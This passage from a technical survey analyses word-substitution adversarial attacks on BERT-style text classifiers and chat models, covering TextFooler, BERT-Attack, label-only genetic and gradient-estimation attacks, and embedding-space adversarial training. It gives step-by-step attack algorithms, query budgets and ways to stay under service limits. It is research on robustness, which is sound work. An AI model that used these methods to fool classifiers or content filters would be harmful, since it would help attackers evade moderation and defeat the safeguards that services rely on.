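The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" embeddings, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues built in 2016 by pushing synonyms together and antonyms apart. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Rank the words by importance and drop stop words such as "the".
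2. For the next word on the list, take the 50 nearest words in the embedding space, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
3. Discard candidates with a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and discard it if the similarity between the two versions of the text is not above a threshold ε.
5. If any surviving candidate changes the prediction, use the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop.
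6. Otherwise, use the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct class, if any does, and return to step 2.

For step 4, a neural network called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns each text into a vector, and the attack computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Jin and colleagues give no value for ε. In their description, the attack compares the new text with the original, but in their published algorithm it compares the new text with the text as edited so far, so the meaning can drift. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart, so two such steps in the same direction would reduce the similarity to the original to 0.62.

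### How BERT-Attack draws candidates from a language model

A word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space are the same in every sentence. To find replacements that fit the context, *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT, which was originally trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. The target model was often another copy of BERT, further trained on a classification task.

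BERT-Attack ranks words by replacing each one with a mask token and measuring how far the model's raw score for the correct class falls. It edits only a set percentage of the words, starting with the most important.

To find candidate replacements, BERT-Attack passes the original text through BERT once, with no word hidden, and takes the K most probable tokens at each position. Li and colleagues explain why they leave every word visible with the example "I like the cat." If the attacker hid "cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog". With "cat" visible, the suggestions should stay closer to the original meaning.

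Some words consist of several tokens. For a word of t tokens, BERT-Attack forms all Kᵗ combinations of the K suggestions for each token and keeps those to which BERT assigns the highest probability. With K = 50 and three tokens, that is 125,000 combinations. This may be why the documentation of TextAttack, a software library that includes both attacks, has a warning that its version of BERT-Attack is "super slow". Li and colleagues reported 16.0 seconds per film review for their own version, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler.

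The attack tries the candidates for a word one at a time and stops at the first that changes the prediction. If none does, it keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

BERT's predictions do not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, because both fit the same contexts. Li and colleagues therefore use a dictionary to remove antonyms, but only for sentiment classification. They acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

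### One sentence through both attacks

Suppose a classifier gives "The dialogue is sharp throughout" a 0.92 probability of being positive, and both attacks rank "sharp" first. TextFooler might find these candidates, here with a sentence threshold of 0.85:

| Candidate | Word similarity | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crisp | 0.80 | adjective | 0.95 | 0.84 |
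| keen | 0.77 | adjective | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| sharply | 0.75 | adverb, discarded | – | – |
| harsh | 0.73 | adjective | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| dull | 0.20, discarded | – | – | – |

The counter-fitted embeddings exclude the direct antonym, "dull". But each word has one vector for all its senses, and "harsh" is close to "sharp" in the sense of "sharp criticism". "Harsh" is the only candidate that changes the prediction, so TextFooler chooses it and produces "The dialogue is harsh throughout", which could easily be a complaint.

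BERT-Attack might receive these suggestions, in order of probability:

| Candidate | Antonym filter | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| good | kept | 0.90 |
| dull | removed | – |
| weak | kept | 0.04 |
| witty | not tried | – |

A dictionary probably lists "dull", but not "weak", as an antonym of "sharp", so the filter removes "dull" and the attack stops at "The dialogue is weak throughout". On a task other than sentiment, the attack would have no antonym filter, and "dull" would pass too.

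A sentence-similarity test may not catch either replacement, because four of the five words are unchanged. Jin and colleagues note that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses for this test, is less sensitive to changes in meaning in texts shorter than 20 tokens. When they removed the test, BERT's accuracy under attack fell only from 11.5% to 6.2% on single sentences from film reviews and from 13.6% to 11.2% on full reviews, so the test was blocking few attacks.

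The classifier is right to call "The dialogue is weak throughout" negative, yet the attack counts this as a success.

### Why one "distance" and one "space" are not enough

In the comparison table by Gao and colleagues, each attack has a single distance and a single space. TextFooler and BERT-Attack need several entries:

| | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Scores | Scores |
| Search | Over texts | Over texts |
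| Source of candidates | Counter-fitted embedding space | BERT's predictions in context |
| Constraints | Cosine similarity of words and of sentences, same part of speech | Limit on the share of words changed, antonym filter for sentiment, sentence similarity |
| Reported size | Percentage of words changed | Percentage of words changed |

TextFooler uses an embedding space only to look up neighbours, and that space is separate from the target model, so "embedding space" would be a poor label for the attack.

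The meaning of ε also varies. It is the maximum number of character edits allowed in DeepWordBug, the minimum acceptable sentence similarity in TextFooler, and the maximum percentage of words that can be changed in BERT-Attack.

For vectors scaled to length 1, the L2 distance is √(2 − 2cos), so a cosine similarity above 0.7 means a distance below about 0.77. This limit applies to each replacement separately, so TextFooler could replace every word in the ranked list without violating the threshold, as long as the sentence test still passed.

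TextAttack's code separates search, candidate generation and constraints. Its versions of TextFooler and BERT-Attack use the same greedy search but generate candidate replacements differently and apply different constraints.

### Results against BERT

Both papers tested their attacks on BERT models trained for each task, using 1,000 test examples per dataset. The datasets include news articles labelled real or fake, Yelp business reviews, and SNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The SNLI rows show attacks on the hypothesis, the second sentence of each pair.

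| Dataset (average words) | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news (885) | TextFooler | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | BERT-Attack | 97.8% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
| Yelp (about 155) | TextFooler | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| | BERT-Attack | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| IMDB (215) | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
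| | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG's News (43) | TextFooler | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | BERT-Attack | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| SNLI (8) | TextFooler | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| | BERT-Attack | 89.4% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |

The TextFooler figures come from Jin and colleagues. Li and colleagues list slightly different ones for Yelp: an original accuracy of 95.6%, 12.8% of words changed and 743 queries.

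BERT-Attack lowers accuracy slightly more than TextFooler on four of the five datasets, but its main advantage is that it needs fewer changes and queries. On the fake news dataset, it replaces about 10 words per article, while TextFooler replaces about 104. Making fewer replacements does not show that it preserves meaning better, since a single replacement that reverses a sentence's meaning may be enough to change the prediction.

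Older models were easier to attack. TextFooler lowered the accuracy of a word-level LSTM on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words, and that of a convolutional network from 89.2% to 0.0% by changing 3.5%.

Both teams asked people to check small samples. For TextFooler, two judges rated 100 examples from each of two datasets. They gave the altered and original versions the same class for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of SNLI pairs. For BERT-Attack, three judges labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts per dataset. Their accuracy was 91% on original IMDB texts and 85% on altered ones. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, it fell from 90% to 70%.

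In tasks with sentence pairs, a small change in meaning can change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, so a model is right to change its answer when "kid" is replaced with "girl".

### What happened when researchers tightened the constraints

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argued that earlier researchers were wrong to ask people whether two sentences were "similar", because readers may say yes when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum.

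TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, while those from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which finds replacements with a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples. Judges could tell altered sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

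The researchers then built a stricter version, TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search. They used human ratings to choose new similarity thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also rejected any change that introduced an error flagged by the grammar checker. The table shows attack success rates against BERT and the average ratings for preserved meaning.

| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted |
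|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word threshold. On IMDB, removing only the word threshold raised success to 87.1%, removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%.

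Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's original word threshold as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7. If the version Morris and colleagues tested used 0.5, some of its bad replacements came from a looser setting than the one Jin and colleagues described.

These results show that most of TextFooler's success depended on replacements that the stricter tests reject, though the tests can also reject good replacements. In the example above, a word threshold of 0.9 would exclude "crisp", a reasonable synonym, as well as "harsh". The low success rates therefore describe BERT's resistance to one source of candidates under one set of filters. Morris and colleagues do not determine how well BERT would handle paraphrases that rigorously preserve meaning.

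The stricter constraints also changed how useful the examples were for training. Jin and colleagues had reported that adding TextFooler's examples to the training data made BERT somewhat harder to attack. Morris and colleagues repeated this with five random starting points and found that neither TextFooler's nor TFAdjusted's examples changed robustness significantly. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on normal texts, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly.

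### Later human studies

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants labelled altered texts less accurately than originals, and they also report results for each attack. The texts were reviews of at most 50 words, and the target model was DistilBERT.

| | Original texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the correct sentiment | 88.78% | 85.9% | 71.1% |
| Readers thought a computer had altered the text | 21.43% | 61.5% | 63.9% |
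| Clarity of meaning (1 to 4) | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.40 |
| Original meaning preserved (1 to 4) | – | 2.47 | 2.07 |

The drop in correct labels was statistically significant for BERT-Attack but not for TextFooler. BAE and CLARE, which also use masked language models, did even worse, with 55.4% of labels correct for each, close to guessing. This fits the concern that words chosen to suit the context may reverse the meaning. But two attacks that do not take candidates from such models also produced significant drops, so the source of candidates does not fully explain the drops.

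The TextFooler result partly answers the objection by Morris and colleagues. TextFooler often fails the stricter test of preserving meaning, but it usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, at least on short reviews, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly positive or negative. An attacker who needs readers to trust the text has a harder task, because readers were suspicious of most of the altered texts.

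Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether readers gave the correct label. The percentage of words changed, which both attack papers report as a measure of quality, is therefore a poor guide to whether an example is valid.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a harsher conclusion in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimating that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They asked people to judge individual replacements in four attacks on BERT and combined the answers with a probabilistic analysis. Such estimates depend heavily on how many words an attack changes. If each replacement independently had a 70% chance of preserving meaning, all five replacements in a text would do so only 17% of the time. This may explain part of the gap between their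 result and the high share of correct sentiment labels for TextFooler.

The benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) used human annotators to filter examples from a range of attacks. For most attacks, they rejected more than 85% of the successful examples, including texts too ambiguous for them to agree on. After filtering, every attack's success rate was below 11%. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise found that most attacks fooled their targets but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the correct label.

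*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a more favourable result, with crowd workers only 2% less accurate on altered IMDB reviews than on the originals. That test covered 100 examples of the researchers' own attack, and long reviews can be changed in more places before their overall opinion becomes unclear.

People also find the task hard. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to alter film reviews by hand under strict rules on validity. The participants fooled the classifier in about half the cases, and in most comparisons their texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of automatic attacks. Some of the awkwardness may therefore come from allowing only single-word replacements.

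One reply to these criticisms is that researchers can tune the constraints. TFAdjusted supports this, because it still found some examples that readers accepted. In one, a sentence advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive. But people have to judge where to set the thresholds, and automatic checks can miss problems that readers notice. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while readers who saw the originals alongside said that the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%.

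### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, ran the two attacks on BERT-base (110 million parameters), RoBERTa-base (125 million) and Flan-T5 (250 million). They report that TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 93.75% of the texts it attacked but never succeeded against Flan-T5, and that BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa.

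This is weak evidence that the last two models are more robust. BERT classified only 48% of the texts correctly before the attack, which is no better than guessing on a two-class task. The RoBERTa result comes from only seven attacked texts. Even if the true success rate were 35%, an attacker would fail on all seven about 5% of the time. RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack was also low, at 35% in one table and 20% in another. A model whose predictions depend little on its input can appear robust because changing the words rarely changes the prediction.

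Tests on larger models have used related attacks. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes a transfer attack, which prepares its texts on models other than the target. It reports higher success rates than competing methods against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 on AG's News and Yelp reviews. HAWR, one method in the comparison, succeeded against Mistral on only 20.4% and 22.3% of texts from the two datasets. These rates are weak evidence of how TextFooler or BERT-Attack would perform on the same models, because those two attacks query the target. The closest evidence comes from Dubrovsky and colleagues, who found that BAE, which like BERT-Attack uses BERT's suggestions, lowered the scores of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

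Small classifiers are still relevant targets because they are cheap and accurate. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tested three models on 1,000 examples from the Assassin dataset. A BERT model trained for the task scored 98.4%, while two larger general-purpose models, LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B, scored 98.1% and 95.6% without any training or examples for the task.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects replaced words using a language model originally trained to spot words that another model had swapped in. It masks the most suspicious words and squares the resulting change in the classifier's confidence in its answer. A drop from 0.90 to 0.40 gives 0.25, whereas a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 gives 0.0025. The detector flags a text when this number exceeds a threshold, and it needs only two queries to the classifier.

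Zhu and colleagues report that their detector outperformed existing ones against four word-replacement attacks. In their threat model, for which they give TextFooler as an example, the attacker can query the classifier, but they do not mention queries to the detector. An attacker who could query both might search for replacements that change the prediction without being detected.

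## Attacks that see only the predicted label

The importance ranking that TextFooler and BERT-Attack use mostly fails when the attacker sees only the label, because deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class. An attacker who deletes each word of a 200-word review in turn may make 200 queries and get the same label every time. *TextDecepter* (2020), an early label-only attack, describes finding the important words in this setting as "nontrivial".

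Most label-only attacks therefore start by replacing words at random until the model misclassifies the text, which usually leaves it badly damaged. They then work back towards the original, restoring words as long as the label stays wrong and looking for closer replacements for the rest. By this stage the text is near the boundary between two classes, where changing a single word often changes the label, so the attacker learns more from each query.

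### An example with eight queries

Suppose a classifier labels "A charming story with brilliant acting" positive, and still does so after the attacker deletes any one of the four main words. Those four queries would give no ranking. Working backwards might go like this:

| Query | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A charming tale with brilliant acting | positive |
| 2 | A cute tale with brilliant acting | positive |
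| 3 | A cute tale with glaring acting | negative |
| 4 | A charming tale with glaring acting | negative |
| 5 | A cute story with glaring acting | negative |
| 6 | A charming story with glaring acting | positive |
| 7 | A charming tale with bright acting | positive |
| 8 | A charming tale with dazzling acting | negative |

The attacker uses queries 1 to 3 to find a misclassified text. Queries 4 and 5 show that the text stays misclassified if either "charming" or "story" is restored, but query 6 shows that restoring both brings back the correct label. The attacker restores only "charming" and tries other synonyms for "brilliant". The final text has two replacements and still praises the film.

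### Maheshwary and colleagues: a genetic search

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, combined this approach with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and repeatedly mixes and alters them. Later papers call the attack HLBB, HLGA or HLA. It runs as follows:

1. Pick 30% of the positions at random. Replace those words one by one with random synonyms until the label changes. The synonyms come from the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses, and must have the same part of speech.
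2. Test each original word by restoring it alone. Then restore the words that passed one after another, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, and stop just before the correct label returns.
3. Create a population by altering the text once at each position that still differs. Each alteration first tries the original word. If that brings back the correct label, it tries every synonym and keeps the misclassified text most similar to the original.
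4. Choose two parent texts, favouring those most similar to the original. Create new texts by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and discard any that the model classifies correctly.
5. Alter the surviving texts as in step 3, keep the best text found so far, and repeat from step 4 for up to 100 rounds.

The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues judged its candidates by the model's probabilities. An attacker who sees only the label instead judges them by similarity to the original, which the Universal Sentence Encoder can compute without querying the model, and uses the label only to check whether a candidate succeeds.

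Selection only weakly favors parents with higher similarity. The chance of choosing a text as a parent is proportional to e raised to its similarity, so a text with a similarity of 0.9 is only about 1.22 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.7. Most of the improvement probably comes from the alterations, which can take 51 queries each. A population of 30 could therefore use about 1,500 queries in a single round.

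Against BERT, the attack lowered accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.0% to 1.1% by changing 3.13% of the words. The final accuracy and the share of words changed are both lower than in TextFooler's published result. This doesn't show that labels are as useful as probabilities, because Maheshwary and colleagues report no query counts, set no query limit and, unlike TextFooler, impose no minimum similarity.

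Restoring original words accounts for much of the reduction in changed words. On IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring originals without the genetic search reduced this to 6.0%, and using both reduced it to 3.1%.

Human judges assigned the same class as the original to 96% of a sample of altered IMDB reviews and 92% of altered SNLI pairs. But one published example of a successful attack is probably not an adversarial example. The premise says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changes "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the hypothesis. The hypothesis no longer follows from the premise, so the model's change from "entailment" to "neutral" is correct.

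### TextHoaxer and LeapAttack: directions in embedding space

Two later attacks keep a single candidate text instead of a population. They treat each replacement as a movement in embedding space from the original word's vector to the new word's. They use public counter-fitted embeddings, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target model's own embeddings or gradients. The only attack listed under embedding space in the table by Gao and colleagues is white-box, but these two show that an attack can work in embedding space without white-box access.

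Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, collect the movements in a matrix P with one row per word. The attack adds a random matrix U, scaled by a step size β, to get a trial matrix P + βU. It converts each row into the synonym nearest to the new point by L2 distance, and replaces words, largest movement first, until the model misclassifies the text. It then compares the trial text v with the current text x′ and estimates, for word i,

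gᵢ = −[sim(x, v) − sim(x, x′)] / β · uᵢ,

where x is the original text, sim is the similarity of two sentences and uᵢ is row i of U. The attack moves against gᵢ. If β is 0.5 and the trial raises the similarity from 0.70 to 0.76, then gᵢ = −0.12uᵢ, so each word moves a little further in the direction it has just tried. Two penalties discourage large movements and large numbers of changed words.

The attack uses the labels to choose which trial texts count, but it computes the direction from sentence similarity. It scales every row by a single similarity difference, so the estimate gives little information about which word caused the improvement.

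LeapAttack, by Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *LeapAttack*, does estimate its direction from labels. After restoring original words to bring the text near the boundary, it samples five synonyms for each word that still differs and queries the model with each. A synonym scores +1 if the model still misclassifies the text and −1 if it does not. The direction for the word is

g = 1/(k − 1) · Σ (μₗ − μ̄) dₗ,

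where k is the number of synonyms sampled, dₗ is the movement from the current word to synonym l, μₗ is its score and μ̄ is the average score.

Take three synonyms in a two-dimensional space:

| Movement | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1) | +1 | 2/3 |
| (−0.2, 0.3) | −1 | −4/3 |
| (0.1, −0.3) | +1 | 2/3 |

The formula gives g ≈ (0.30, −0.27). The attack picks the synonym whose movement has the highest cosine similarity with g. Of these three, the last has the highest, at 0.87, but the attack compares all available synonyms, including those it has not queried. If all five sampled synonyms get the same label, every weight is zero and the attack gets no direction for the word, so the text has to be near the boundary first.

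The estimated direction points towards the wrong class rather than the original meaning, but a word that pushes the prediction further into the wrong class may let the attack restore other words in the next round. When Ye and colleagues replaced the estimated direction with a random choice, the attack on a convolutional network changed 13.3% of the words in AG's News items instead of 9.0%.

### What equal query limits show

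All the methods in these two papers use the random start from Maheshwary and colleagues. That step determines whether an attack succeeds, so the methods have identical success rates and differ only in the quality of their texts. The table gives the share of words changed in attacks on BERT, with the number of queries in brackets for attacks that ran until they stopped improving.

| Dataset | Genetic, 1,000 queries | TextHoaxer, 1,000 queries | Genetic, run to the end | LeapAttack, run to the end |
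|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 14.5% | 11.9% | 13.4% (1,905) | 10.4% (750) |
| AG's News | 17.8% | 15.8% | 12.8% (7,137) | 10.9% (2,572) |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 9.6% | 7.1% (10,431) | 6.0% (2,908) |
| IMDB | 5.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% (10,004) | 2.9% (2,795) |

TextHoaxer is better than the genetic search at 1,000 queries, but on the three datasets with longer texts it stops improving at around 1,400 queries, and the genetic search eventually overtakes it. At 1,400 queries on AG's News, LeapAttack changed 12.4% of the words and TextHoaxer 15.7%.

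These differences may matter little to readers. In the TextHoaxer paper, people ranked the outputs of six methods by similarity to the original. TextHoaxer and the genetic attack tied with an average rank of 3.39, and the worst method averaged 3.67.

Both papers also list results for TextFooler and DeepWordBug, but run them with labels in place of probabilities and with the same random start. Those results show how badly score-based ranking works without scores and do not measure the original attacks.

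Label-only attackers can also learn from earlier queries which words matter. *TextHacker* (2022) builds a table of word importance from the history of label changes. With 500 queries per text on three datasets, it reports success rates 10.0% to 13.1% above the genetic attack and 4.3% to 9.3% above TextHoaxer, with similar shares of words changed. *LimeAttack* (2023) starts from the unaltered text instead of a damaged one, on the grounds that a poor random start limits both success and quality.

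### LBA, 2026: fewer queries by screening candidates first

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, set much lower query limits, from 50 for a short review to 1,000 for a long one, and count the queries spent on the random start. They base the limits on the average number of queries TextFooler needs.

| Dataset | TextFooler's average | Tiny limit | Tight limit | Moderate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
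| Film-review sentences | 110 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| AG's News | 255 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Yelp | 406 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| IMDB | 733 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |

After the random start and a first round of restoring words, LBA picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes a random synonym there. It can return to a position later, so an early choice is not final. Before spending a query, it calculates an acceptance score based on

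π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x).

Q combines similarity to the original (weight 0.25), the reduction in changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and fluency (0.10). A measures how often changes at the chosen position have produced a wrong label so far. If f(j) is that count for position j, then

A = e^f(j) / (e^f(1) + … + e^f(n)).

A position with three such changes scores e² ≈ 7.4 times as high as a position with one, so early luck can have a large influence. The attack compares the candidate's π with that of the current text and adds a correction based on similarity. It then accepts or rejects the candidate partly at random, using Metropolis-Hastings sampling, and sends only accepted candidates to the target model. If the model misclassifies one, LBA tries to restore more original words.

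The printed formula for Q probably contains a mistake. It adds the fluency term, which is larger for less natural text, so it would reward awkward wording.

Guo and colleagues attacked 500 texts from each dataset. Their label-only baselines were the genetic attack, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and *HQA-Attack* (2024), which judges a direction for each word from one intermediate synonym so that it need not query them all. With the tiny limits, the attacks on BERT changed these shares of the words:

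| Dataset | Success rate (all methods) | Genetic | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 90.7% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| AG's News | 78.0% | 39.3% | 25.4% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 14.3% |
| Yelp | 97.1% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| IMDB | 87.3% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 17.9% | 4.2% |

LBA's lead shrinks on short texts as the query limit rises. With 150 queries per film-review sentence, its altered sentences had an average similarity to the originals of 0.8741, against 0.8735 for HQA-Attack, though LBA still changed fewer words (12.1% against 14.4%).

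The attacks have equal query limits but different objectives. LBA's formula includes all four of the paper's main quality measures, with the most weight on the share of words changed, while several of the other attacks are designed mainly to maximize similarity. Guo and colleagues also tuned LBA's weights on attacks against BERT on film-review sentences, which is one of the tests they report.

Counting label changes explains only part of the result. Without A, LBA changed 16.6% of the words in film-review sentences instead of 14.0%. The paper says this test used the tight limit, but the 14.0% matches its result for the tiny limit. If the limit was tiny, LBA without A still changed fewer words than TextHoaxer, which changed 21.6%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method, such as screening candidates for quality before querying.

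With 150 queries per film-review sentence, the label-only methods succeeded on 94.6% of the texts, compared with 73.2% for TextFooler, a score-based attack that can see the model's probabilities. The higher rate partly reflects looser constraints, because the label-only methods can make many replacements without meeting a minimum similarity.

The other targets were a convolutional network, an LSTM, two chat models with 7 billion parameters (LLaMA 2 and Vicuna) and a model labelled GPT-4o in the results. The paper's setup lists this last model as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", which looks like the name of a small text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model was used. With the tiny limit on film-review sentences, the attacks succeeded on 89.6% of texts against LLaMA 2, 96.6% against Vicuna and 71.7% against the model labelled GPT-4o. Against that model, LBA changed 19.8% of the words and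 HQA-Attack changed 31.8%.

Many of these successes may not be adversarial examples. In one restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks". Ten volunteers gave the original sentiment for 90.6% of LBA's altered IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of its altered film-review sentences. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave the original label for 66.2% of the sentences LBA had altered under the tiny limit, compared with 91.5% of unaltered ones. Counting only those 66.2% would reduce the success rate against BERT from 90.7% to about 60%.

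### How realistic is label-only access?

Guo and colleagues justify the label-only setting by saying that most real services do not return confidence scores. Some services do, including the Perspective API that motivated DeepWordBug, and a label-only test underestimates what an attacker could do to them.

Limits on queries are easier to document. In 2022, Ye and colleagues noted that Microsoft's Azure Text Analytics allowed 5,000 free requests a month. Based on the average query counts in their experiment, the genetic attack would need more than two months' allowance for one Yelp review, while LeapAttack could finish one review a month. An attack limited to 200 queries per review could process 25 reviews a month. Attackers can pay for more requests or open more accounts, but a service may notice hundreds of nearly identical texts long before an attacker reaches a limit. Guo and colleagues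 mention this risk but do not test their attack against a service that looks for such patterns.

An attacker can avoid most queries by training a substitute model and hoping that attacks on it transfer to the target. Maheshwary and colleagues object that this takes substantial resources and that transfer is uncertain. Their results partly support the second objection. IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT lowered a convolutional network's accuracy only from 89.2% to 85.0%. On SNLI, however, texts altered to fool BERT lowered another model's accuracy from 84.0% to 38.5%, although some of those edits may have changed the correct answer.

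These tests may also understate how useful a substitute model can be to an attacker. A label-only attack restores words until the text barely fools its target, so the text may not fool a model with a slightly different decision boundary. An attacker who plans to transfer a text could leave it further inside the wrong class. *Q-FAKER* assumes even less access than the label-only attacks. Its attacker sees no labels from the target, uses a substitute trained on different data and gets only one attempt per text. That setting avoids query limits and logs, but it excludes an attacker who sends a few queries to check which of several prepared texts works.

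## Perturbing embeddings without producing a text

Someone who can only type into a text box has to send real texts, so all the attacks described so far produce one, even those that search among vectors. People who train or analyse a model can feed it any vector, including one that matches no word, so they can use the distances from image research exactly as defined. Researchers use this access to train models on shifted embeddings and to prove that no permitted change of wording can alter a model's answer.

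### Training on shifted embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, wanted text classifiers to make fewer mistakes on ordinary texts. Training on slightly altered images had already reduced image classifiers' mistakes on ordinary images. The one-hot vectors that represent words can't be altered slightly, so Miyato et al. altered the word embeddings instead.

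Write s for all the embeddings of a text, joined into one long vector, and y for the correct class. The gradient g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s) points in the direction that makes the correct class more likely. The method moves the text the opposite way:

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Dividing g by its own L2 length gives a vector of length 1, so r always has length ε. The training loss is the usual one plus

−(1/N) · Σ log p(yₙ | sₙ + rₙ),

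which is the average loss on the shifted versions of the N labelled texts. The method recomputes the shifts at every training step, because the best direction changes as the model learns.

Suppose the text is "a dull film", each embedding has two coordinates, and g is (0, 0) for "a", (12, 0) for "dull" and (3, 4) for "film". The length of g is √(144 + 9 + 16) = 13. With ε = 1.3, "dull" moves by (−1.2, 0), "film" moves by (−0.3, −0.4) and "a" doesn't move. Unlike in the fast gradient sign method, ε limits the length of the combined change to all the words, and the word with the steepest slope moves furthest.

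The embeddings are themselves parameters that change during training, which creates a loophole. If a model multiplied all its embeddings by 100 and divided the weights that read them by 100, its predictions would stay the same, but a step of length 1.3 would have a hundredth of its former effect. The model would appear to resist the shifts without having become any more stable. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embedding vₖ of each word k:

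v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) and Var(v) are the frequency-weighted mean and variance of the embeddings over the dictionary. After this step, every coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the model can't make ε insignificant by enlarging the embeddings.

On IMDB film reviews, a related method called virtual adversarial training reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%, which equalled the best published result. It looks for the shift that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, then trains the model to keep them the same despite that shift. This doesn't require the correct answer, so the model could also learn from 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

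Random shifts helped less than either adversarial method. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so moving along it barely changes the loss. "Bad" remained among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" with random shifts, as it did with no shifts.

Miyato and colleagues did not propose their method as a defence, because the shifted vectors match no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. A model trained this way might still resist real edits better, but that needs a separate test.

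### Does the training help against real edits?

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran such a test. They trained their character-level AG's News classifier in four ways and attacked each version with HotFlip, using only character flips. For the version trained on embedding noise, they adapted the method of Miyato and colleagues to character embeddings. The black-box edits were random character changes that the attacker tried by querying the model.

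| Training | Errors on unaltered texts | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With black-box edits | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

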